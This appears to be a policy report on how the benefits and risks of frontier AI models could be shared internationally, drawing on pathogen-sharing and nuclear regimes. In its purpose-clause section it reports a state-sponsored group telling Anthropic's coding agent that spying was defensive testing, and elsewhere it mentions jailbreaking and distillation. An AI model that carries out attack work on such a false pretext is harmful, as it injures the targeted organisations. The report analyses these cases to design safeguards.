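One option is to share the computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that developers need to build AI. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local developers, as part of a $1 billion programme for Kenya. Governments could also pool computing power, much as European states share equipment at the physics laboratory CERN. This option supports self-determination most, because local developers can build systems for languages, crops and diseases that foreign companies neglect.

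Each input to AI development is much less useful without the others. Chips are of little use to a country whose engineers have left, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Recipients could also use the chips to train a dangerous model. Renting them computing power through the cloud reduces that risk, because the provider can check roughly what they are running and stop it.

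Another option is to give other countries access to finished models. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. The sum is tiny, but it shows how such financing can serve two motives at once, giving buyers useful tools and winning American companies customers who might otherwise have gone to a Chinese supplier.

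Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. But customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and some leading developers were already losing money.

The last option is to share profits. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. The promise costs little while such profits seem remote, but this also makes it easy to abandon later unless it is legally binding. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this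 model to attract investors.

Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid. Their record on aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends would depend less on governments' yearly decisions about aid. The fund would also gain value as the companies did, which would presumably happen as their products caused more disruption.

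Sharing money is the best way to support economic growth because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. It also avoids giving anyone a dangerous model, although a government could use the money to buy chips.

These proposals may be unnecessary if AI spreads anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times. This argument is stronger now that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Many of these people would benefit more from power lines or fibre-optic cables than from a cheaper AI subscription. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding such infrastructure immediately, partly because it carries few security risks.

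### Safety rules in exchange for access

Every country gains if dangerous models stay contained, but each may gain more by letting its own developers ignore the rules. Some authors therefore propose sharing benefits only with governments that agree to apply common safety standards and to keep high-risk models from countries outside the agreement. These governments would receive models, computing power or money, and would lose them if they broke the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe for an American-led alliance of this kind, modelled on Atoms for Peace.

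In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear material for electricity, medicine and farming, and keep it out of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for that purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

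Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But nuclear assistance also helped at least one country, India, build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the treaty, and the supply agreement relied on its promise rather than on inspections. Dennis and colleagues also write that the treaty left a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and those without, which has become increasingly contentious.

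Compliance would be harder to check for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing the stock and comparing it with the records, but copying model weights leaves the original unchanged. Computing power is a better target for inspection because large training runs need thousands of chips, which are kept in known places. Cloud companies could classify what their customers are running, and chipmakers might build controls into the chips, although that needs much more research.

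The bargain also depends on offering something that countries can't easily get elsewhere. Few countries could have built a reactor alone in the 1950s, but anyone can now download a capable open-weight model. Offering large amounts of computing power would probably secure more cooperation than offering access to models, except in the case of the newest tools for defending computer networks.

Recipients would also have to trust the provider, which the American order of June 2026 made harder even for close allies. A country that reorganises its public services around promised access may end up worse off than before if the provider withdraws that access. Under the nuclear treaty, an international agency carries out inspections, so the supplier is not the only judge of whether a customer has met its obligations. An American-led AI alliance would need a similar arrangement to attract countries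 beyond the usual allies.

Dennis and colleagues describe a more cynical version of the bargain, in which a government restricts a technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The recipient would be making those concessions to regain access to a technology it could buy before.

A credible promise of shared gains might also persuade some states not to race for their own advanced models, since they would have less to lose by falling behind. But in theoretical models of AI competition, the effect depends on what the leader shares. Sharing money makes losing less harmful, while sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to think it could win, and so draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

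### Hosted access as an answer to proliferation

The main objection to sharing AI is that it spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A shared model that helps a clinic design a treatment may also help somebody design a pathogen, and the victims could be in any country. Kembery and colleagues write that a poor decision about access made anywhere creates risks everywhere.

The usual reply is that a developer can let others use a model without giving them its weights. Dennis and colleagues discuss such hosted access as a form of "structured access", in which the developer can also limit how far customers modify the model's behaviour. Kembery and colleagues suggest that developers also look for reversible ways to offer some of the uses that now require weights, such as a hosted service for fine-tuning. Project Glasswing showed that a company can offer hosted access abroad even to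 a model it considers too dangerous for general release.

This reply addresses the concern that copies of a model can't be recalled once they are shared. It is a weaker answer to the risk that people with accounts will jailbreak or distill the model. The remaining danger depends on how well the developer checks its customers and how quickly it notices abuse.

Hosted access also brings back the problem of dependence. A developer can stop an attacker by cutting off access, and its government could use the same power to threaten a country whose hospitals or tax offices rely on the model. A country that mainly wants cheaper medical advice or better software may accept this risk, but hosted access leaves out much of what a country seeking technological self-determination wants.

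Some forms of sharing largely avoid this choice. Governments could pay for narrower tools, such as systems that diagnose crop diseases, which help farmers and are of little use to an attacker. They could also share a sensitive system's results without sharing the system. The United States does this with space tracking, giving other governments, including China's, data to prevent satellite collisions.

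### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The panel summarises the evidence, and all 193 member states can discuss it with companies, academics and civil society at the Dialogue.

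The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reports that the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres has promised, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026), proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI "and share in its rewards".

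Neither body can compel a developer to give access, a government to pay or anyone to restrict a model. The General Assembly resolution that created them does not bind states on such matters. Unlike WHO's flu network, which holds viruses that companies want, the UN has no advanced models or large supply of chips to withhold. The panel may still help governments that have no AI experts of their own and would otherwise rely on what developers tell them.

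### The network of government AI institutes

In 2024, governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes that study how to test AI models. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name.

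The institutes have run three joint testing exercises. The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The testers looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Such exercises matter because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different instructions or score its answers differently.

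AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed that year. The guidance explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help attackers, such as test data on biological weapons.

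The network cannot compel access, payment or restriction. Individual members may have such powers under their own laws, as the European Commission does under the AI Act, but these powers do not extend to other members. Members also have their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

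### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created a body aimed mainly at developing countries. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, Russia, Pakistan and South Africa, and more countries joined shortly afterwards. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network.

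WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research and wider access to AI technology. It also plans to match countries that need AI tools with suppliers and to encourage open-source development, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. They may well, since a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models will find it easier to keep using them.

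The organisation is still being set up. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it.

SESEC describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, but mentions no power to make a member pay, supply a model or restrict one. Such a power would fit badly with the organisation's emphasis on national sovereignty. What members receive will probably depend on what China and other suppliers choose to offer.

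At the Shanghai conference in July, China promised to "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). China's draft export rules, which would automatically license open-source releases, are consistent with that promise. But Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, and SESEC's account gives no sign that WAICO's other members could stop them.

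### A seat at the table and the ability to use it

Developing countries have had little part in writing the rules for AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN survey of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN system, which found that the G7 countries had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to be better represented both in talks on benefit-sharing and in decisions about AI generally.

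Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report, that a country is meaningfully included only when it can evaluate models, regulate what public bodies buy, build its own datasets and get computing power. They write that putting developing countries on a list of signatories is easy, but that such representation is not enough. A health ministry with these abilities could test a foreign medical chatbot in local languages before buying it, and reject it if it gave bad advice.

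Countries start from very unequal positions. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. They recommend an international fund for building capacity, and arrangements for countries in different regions to recognise one another's testing tools, so that a small state need not develop everything itself. They also want contracts for foreign AI to include clauses against lock-in, which would let a government change supplier. Such clauses would make hosted access less risky, because a threat to cut it off is weaker if the government can move its data and software elsewhere.

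Cai and Guan published their report for the Shanghai conference, and its emphasis on capability suits the Chinese government, which is offering to supply that capability. Still, the talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement support their argument. African countries took part, but some had only one or two negotiators. A country with so few negotiators can vote on a technical text without being able to check what it would do.

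Representation still matters, because technical skill does not give a government a say in which risks count as acceptable or which models need restrictions. Skilled testers also need access to models. A ministry can download an open-weight model and examine it for as long as it likes, but it can study a closed model only on its developer's terms.

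## Which pathogen-sharing rules could work for model weights

In 2007 Indonesia had samples of the bird flu virus, and companies in richer countries made most of the vaccine, so each side had something the other needed. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, holds both the hazard and the benefit, because both come from the same model weights. A government that wants to use Claude Mythos to protect its banks has nothing equivalent to a virus sample to offer in return.

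| Case | Who holds the hazard | Who makes the benefit | Can people copy it? | Can anyone watch its use? | How soon do substitutes appear? | What a refusal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 samples, 2006–2007 | Indonesia | Vaccine companies, mostly in richer countries | Yes, in a laboratory | Partly, through shipping records | Not for years, for current strains | Promises in 2007, standard contracts in 2011 |
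| Published sequences | Anyone who downloads them | Drug and vaccine companies | Yes, almost free | No; registration shows only who has access | Often at once, from another country | No known bargain |
| Smallpox virus | The United States and Russia | Laboratories and drug companies, mainly in the same two countries | Yes, with great skill | Yes, inspectors visit both sites | Synthesis is now possible | Both countries kept their stocks |
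| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Two research teams and two journals | Laboratories that track the virus | Yes, almost free | No | Two teams already had similar results | A few months' delay |
| Claude Mythos models | Anthropic, subject to American export orders | Anthropic | Not by users, though distillation copies part | Yes | Roughly three to seven months | Safety commitments from Anthropic within 18 days |
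| Open-weight models | Anyone who downloads them | Developers, and anyone who adapts the model | Yes, almost free | No | Many already exist | Nothing, unless the developer withholds the next version |

Smallpox is a closer match for a frontier model than the more famous case of Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples. Other countries have never been able to make the two governments that hold the smallpox virus destroy it, but they did get regular inspections and a say in the research.

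Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, whoever receives a virus sample owes something in return. If the same rule applied to AI models, a hospital that bought access to a model would owe benefits to the company that sold it. For AI, the duty to share benefits has to fall on the developer, and someone has to give the developer a reason to accept it.

Belfield (2025) makes the comparison in a footnote to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield reads the Nagoya Protocol as a deal in which poorer countries supplied genetic resources in return for benefits, and suggests that the public data used to train AI may be a similar resource. Belfield adds that AI misuse in poorer countries could threaten rich ones, as biosafety failures do, but leaves open what bargaining power this would give poorer countries.

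In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and says that readers who find the answer obvious should think twice about publishing very advanced AI models. Scientists did publish the smallpox genome, but his warning is still reasonable for weights, because using them requires no laboratory work.

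Other proposals borrow from different institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes ideas from the World Trade Organization, the UN's civil aviation agency and the climate convention. States have long used these institutions to agree on common rules. The pathogen system adds a contract that applies to each new holder of a dangerous item.

### What a refusal costs the user

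A simple formula shows why Indonesia's refusal had so much force. Let V be the value of a virus, sequence or model to the user, and let s be the share of that value that the best substitute supplies, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A refusal then costs the user V(1 − s). Suppose that V is 100 in each of these illustrative cases:

- **A unique virus strain.** Laboratories have only older strains, which supply a tenth of the value. The refusal costs them 100 × (1 − 0.1) = 90.
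- **A strain with a posted sequence.** The country withholds the sample, but a company can do nine-tenths of its work from the file. The refusal costs it 10. A manufacturer that grows its vaccine in eggs might get only a fifth of the value from the file, so the refusal would cost it 80.
- **A model with a rival months behind.** The rival does four-fifths of what the user needs, and the refusal costs 20.

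The user bears this loss only until an equal substitute arrives. If the values above are monthly and the strain has no equivalent for four years, the user loses 90 × 48 = 4,320 in total. If the rival model catches up in five months, the total is 20 × 5 = 100, less than a fortieth of that. A developer that keeps releasing better models can keep the loss from refusal at 20 a month indefinitely, so the threat to withhold the next model matters more than the threat to withhold this one.

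The value of s depends heavily on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American government tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which suggests an s of about 0.6. But it completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which gives an s of about 0.15. On a test of attacks against browser software, the best closed models reached the most severe outcome in about half of the tasks and Kimi K3 never did, which gives an s of zero.

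A security team that mostly sorts alerts could therefore lose access to its closed model with little effect, but a team that needs to know whether an intruder could take over its whole network would be much worse off. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures probably overstate what an ordinary customer would lose.

The formula leaves out what the refusing party loses. Indonesia gave up outside help in assessing its own outbreak, while an American AI company that cuts off foreign customers loses the revenue from them. Woodward and Rogoyski think this revenue discourages companies from withdrawing access, but note that the June 2026 order overrode this incentive.

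Refusals also encourage people to build substitutes. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States for decades. Russia revived an old system, and China built a new one. Together, the three spent tens of billions of dollars. In the formula, a government that uses its leverage raises s for next time.

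### What poorer states could withhold

The formula also applies to the things AI companies need from other countries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) lists several sources of influence for states caught between the United States and China, including positions in supply chains, data centres, submarine cables and seats in the forums that write standards. Most poor countries have at most one or two of these.

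Data is the nearest equivalent to Indonesia's viruses, but developers already have copies of most of what is public. A country can withhold only what it hasn't published, such as new health records, recordings of a little-studied language, or laboratory results on a local virus. Such data may have no substitute for a particular purpose. A company building a general-purpose model could usually manage without any one country's data, so a country has the most bargaining power with developers of specialised models.

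Countries that export the minerals AI hardware depends on may have some leverage. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission* points out that poorer countries bear much of the environmental damage from mining rare earths. But buyers can stockpile a metal, which doesn't change every winter as influenza does, and can often find another mine. Refusing to export would therefore work only for a country that dominates the supply of some mineral, or for several producers acting together. It would also hurt buyers who have nothing to do with AI and cost the exporter income.

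Sites for data centres may be worth more, depending on when the host bargains. Before construction, a company can compare Kenya's geothermal power with offers from other countries, so s is high. After construction, the company has a great deal to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. A host should therefore get its terms in writing before construction, when it can still refuse with little loss, and rely on the company's need to protect its investment to make it comply afterwards.

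Those terms could borrow the idea of reserving a share of real-time production. For example, the host might reserve a tenth of the data centre's capacity from the day it opens. In a centre with 100,000 processors, that would be 10,000, enough to run large open-weight models for public services. Such a deal can still limit the host's freedom. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt campus, but accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The host would also have less control if the chips needed continuing approval from abroad to work, a safeguard that Belfield discusses for diverted chips.

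Markets give larger countries more leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy models, through its market, regional weight or regulation. A developer can easily replace one small customer, but not a whole region. Love's proposal to attach vaccine obligations to sales rather than samples would suit AI for the same reason. Those obligations would cover only products for the emergency in question, and an AI version could similarly cover models with dangerous abilities and exempt ordinary chatbots.

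Finally, a state can refuse to accept common safety rules. Bengio thinks protection against catastrophic misuse will eventually need every country to take part, and poorer ones will sign a treaty only if it shares AI's benefits and prevents its use for domination. For now this threat is weak, because a few places, such as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, dominate chip production. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would need only those places, which could deny advanced chips to any country that let companies train models without rules.

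That position may improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in two years. More countries could then train or host it, and their agreement to do so carefully would matter more.

### Terms for an imagined agreement

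If governments based a standard agreement for one dangerous model on the PIP Framework's contracts, they would have to change who signs. One of those contracts, SMTA2, is between WHO and the recipient, because laboratories in WHO's network hold the viruses. No international body holds frontier models, so the developer would have to sign. Its home government would also have to sign, because it could otherwise cancel the arrangement with a letter, as the United States effectively did in June 2026.

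The agreement should also expire quickly. WHO's SMTA1 contract ran until the end of 2021 and then renewed automatically for ten years. A ten-year term suits influenza, but a model may stop being unusually dangerous within months. The restrictions should end when freely available models can do the same things, unless the parties agree on a reason to extend them.

#### Recipients

The first clause would specify who may use the model. The international committee that reviews smallpox research is a better precedent for this than the PIP Framework, which is designed to get viruses to any laboratory or company that accepts the terms.

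*Glasswing exposed a governance gap* objects that Anthropic had no agreed criteria or outside accountability when it chose who could prepare for attacks. An American company may think first of the firms that run American infrastructure, while people in a smaller country might put their own government's cybersecurity agency first. Bengio wants an agency to oversee such decisions and thinks it must be international, according to Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026).

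An international panel could write the criteria and hear appeals, while the developer checks identities and runs the service. The rules should not copy the draft PABS annex's distinction between commercial and academic users. According to *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex*, that draft required contracts from commercial users but only looser "terms and conditions" from academic ones. Universities may deserve lighter benefit-sharing obligations, but an attacker could do as much harm with a university account as with a commercial one.

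This clause works for hosted access. When the weights themselves are shared, it controls only the first recipients, so it does little without strong limits on onward transfer.

#### Purpose

As with smallpox research, permission would cover one particular project, such as testing the software of a country's electricity network.

A developer that hosts the model can compare requests with the approved purpose, but requests for attack and defence often look the same. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations, after telling the model that the work was defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The developer should therefore ask for evidence that is harder to fake than a stated purpose, such as proof that the user owns the systems it wants to test.

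For weights, the clause would have legal force but almost no practical effect, because nobody outside could see what a recipient did.

#### Onward transfer

WHO's SMTA2 contract lets signatories exchange viruses freely among themselves, while the smallpox rules forbid laboratories to pass on even fragments of DNA.

Free exchange among signatories would be a mistake for weights, because every copy is another target for thieves, and a thief needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing a copy each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 4% with two holders, 18% with ten and 64% with 50. The same reasoning shows why it was worth reducing the number of smallpox laboratories from 75 to two.

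Belfield describes a middle course for an American-led project that would train models with allies. The project could send the weights securely to one licensed organisation in each participating country. Each organisation would adapt the model and offer hosted access to users in its own country, and inspectors would monitor it as they monitor nuclear power stations. This could work for a few well-protected hosts. Their users would depend less on a foreign server, though they might still depend on the developer for updates.

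For ordinary hosted access, the equivalent rule would forbid users from sharing accounts or distilling the model. The developer could enforce it reasonably well by watching for unusual traffic, though a patient rival could spread its questions over many accounts.

#### Security

Both PIP contracts require recipients to follow WHO's guidelines and national biosafety standards. The smallpox rules add regular inspections.

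Of the pathogen rules, smallpox-style inspection transfers best to model weights. Inspectors can examine buildings, staff vetting and computer networks whether a site holds a virus or a server. They can't establish that no extra copy exists elsewhere, but good security makes a secret copy harder to take. Belfield wrote in 2025 that companies did not yet reach level 3 on a five-level scale for protecting weights. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups and insiders, but only levels 4 and 5 offer protection against determined states.

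National standards alone would be too weak, because a thief would target the country with the lowest standard. But the highest security levels may involve checks on employees' citizenship and foreign relatives, which would exclude many scientists who come from the countries the agreement is supposed to help.

If the developer hosts the model, inspectors would mainly need to check the developer's own site. The user would still have to protect its accounts, but the developer could revoke a stolen password much more easily than it could contain a stolen copy of the weights.

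#### Tracing

WHO's tracking system for pandemic flu viruses and the identifiers proposed for the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system are precedents for tracking model weights. Without such tracking, Brazil's data entered the international system with no record of who downloaded it or which products it helped create, according to The Brussels Times.

Hosted access offers a better record than either system because the developer can log every request and answer. But a foreign government that used the model to examine its tax system would reveal that system's weaknesses to an American company. The agreement should limit how long the developer keeps the logs and who may read them, and let an independent auditor investigate suspected misuse.

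An identifier would do little to help trace weights, because someone who copies the file can also change it, and the copy does not reveal its location. Governments could trace the chips instead. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip an identity and listing its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Some chips could also confirm their location by responding to a coded signal within the expected time. These measures would help governments find the data centres that can run the largest models, but would not show which model each one is running.

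#### Benefits

The PIP Framework's most useful idea for AI is reserving a share of production as it becomes available. A developer could reserve part of its hosted capacity for verified defenders in poorer countries, starting the day it gives anyone outside the company access to a dangerous model. If the share were a tenth, an offer the size of Project Glasswing's $100 million in free use would include $10 million for these defenders. They would get access while other defenders were still repairing their software, rather than after attackers had similar tools.

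The rules could also require users to report the software flaws they find to the software's maintainers, so that everyone who uses it can install the fix. This resembles a laboratory's duty to share what it learns from a virus, and would cost users less than a royalty.

This clause works for hosted access if the developer has a reason to sign. Poorer states would have to provide that reason through access to their markets or data-centre sites, preferably together with a large buyer such as the European Union. The South Centre's reasoning about the PABS annex implies that an AI agreement should not impose binding security rules on poorer states in return for capacity that a company may withdraw at any time.

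If the agreement released the weights themselves, it could not reserve access for anyone, because everyone would get the model at once, including attackers. Countries without computers to run it would benefit least.

#### Emergency access

SMTA2 has an exception that lets a recipient get a virus before signing. Copying that exception for model weights would be dangerous, because nobody could undo the transfer if the recipient then refused the terms.

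An emergency clause makes good sense for hosted access. A hospital under attack needs help within hours, while a review of its application could take days or weeks. The agreement could approve national response teams in advance and give them accounts they could activate at any time. It should promise them a fixed amount of use, because access that the provider can refuse is of little help in an emergency. Shashikant made this complaint about the draft PABS annex, which let manufacturers choose whether to offer products for emergencies short of a pandemic.

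The clause should also protect approved defenders from a sudden shutdown. The home government might promise 30 days' notice, except where it had evidence that a particular user was misusing the model. Washington would probably want a broader national security exception and might refuse to sign without one, so a country should have a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them. They think this would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars.

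#### Breach

Remedies under the PIP contracts are slow. Parties to SMTA1 negotiate and may then ask the Director-General for a recommendation, while disputes under SMTA2 can end in arbitration. An open-weight model might make a dispute over the misuse of an AI model irrelevant before arbitrators could decide it.

A developer that offers hosted access can suspend a user within minutes. But GISAID's dispute over the Wuhan market data showed the danger of letting a provider rule on disputes in which it is a party. The agreement could allow immediate suspensions but require an outside panel to confirm each one within, say, two weeks.

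Suspending a recipient does not stop it from using weights it already has. The best available penalty is to deny it the next model, which would work on a hospital or a university but not on a thief who already has what he wanted. If the developer or its government broke the agreement, a quick payment would help the injured user more than a favourable ruling two years later. The money could come from a deposit paid in advance.

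### Objections to the comparison

Some critics reject access and benefit-sharing even for pathogens. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* argues that the mechanism is fundamentally flawed and cannot achieve equity. The Cali Fund's $7,085 and the small share of vaccine under the PIP Framework support much of that criticism. This is a reason to expect little from the benefits clause unless large markets enforce it, but the clauses on security and emergency accounts would be useful even if nobody shared any revenue.

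Another objection is that AI is too general to treat like a dangerous material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this argument against the nuclear comparison, and warns that the comparison encourages false hopes of stopping models from spreading. The objection also applies to the pathogen comparison, because AI has a far wider range of uses than a virus does. An agreement that tried to cover all advanced AI would fail for this reason. One that covered a few models for several months, to give defenders a head start, would need to delay attackers' access only long enough for defenders to make repairs.

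The most serious objection is that the pathogen rules grew out of a trade that has no equivalent in AI. WHO's laboratories needed Indonesia's viruses, but Anthropic does not need anything comparable from Indonesia. Developers might therefore be unwilling to sign even a well-written contract modelled on SMTA2.

This is largely right about benefits, and better drafting won't solve the problem. But the smallpox rules did not come from such a trade. The United States and Russia admit inspectors although no other country has a virus to offer them in return. They may do so because each wants to see the other's laboratory, and because inspections make it easier to justify keeping the stocks. American and Chinese developers could have similar reasons to accept inspections of how they protect dangerous models, since each country has cause to worry about what criminals might steal from the other. Poorer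 states would gain some safety from this without giving anything in return, but they would still have to bargain separately for access.
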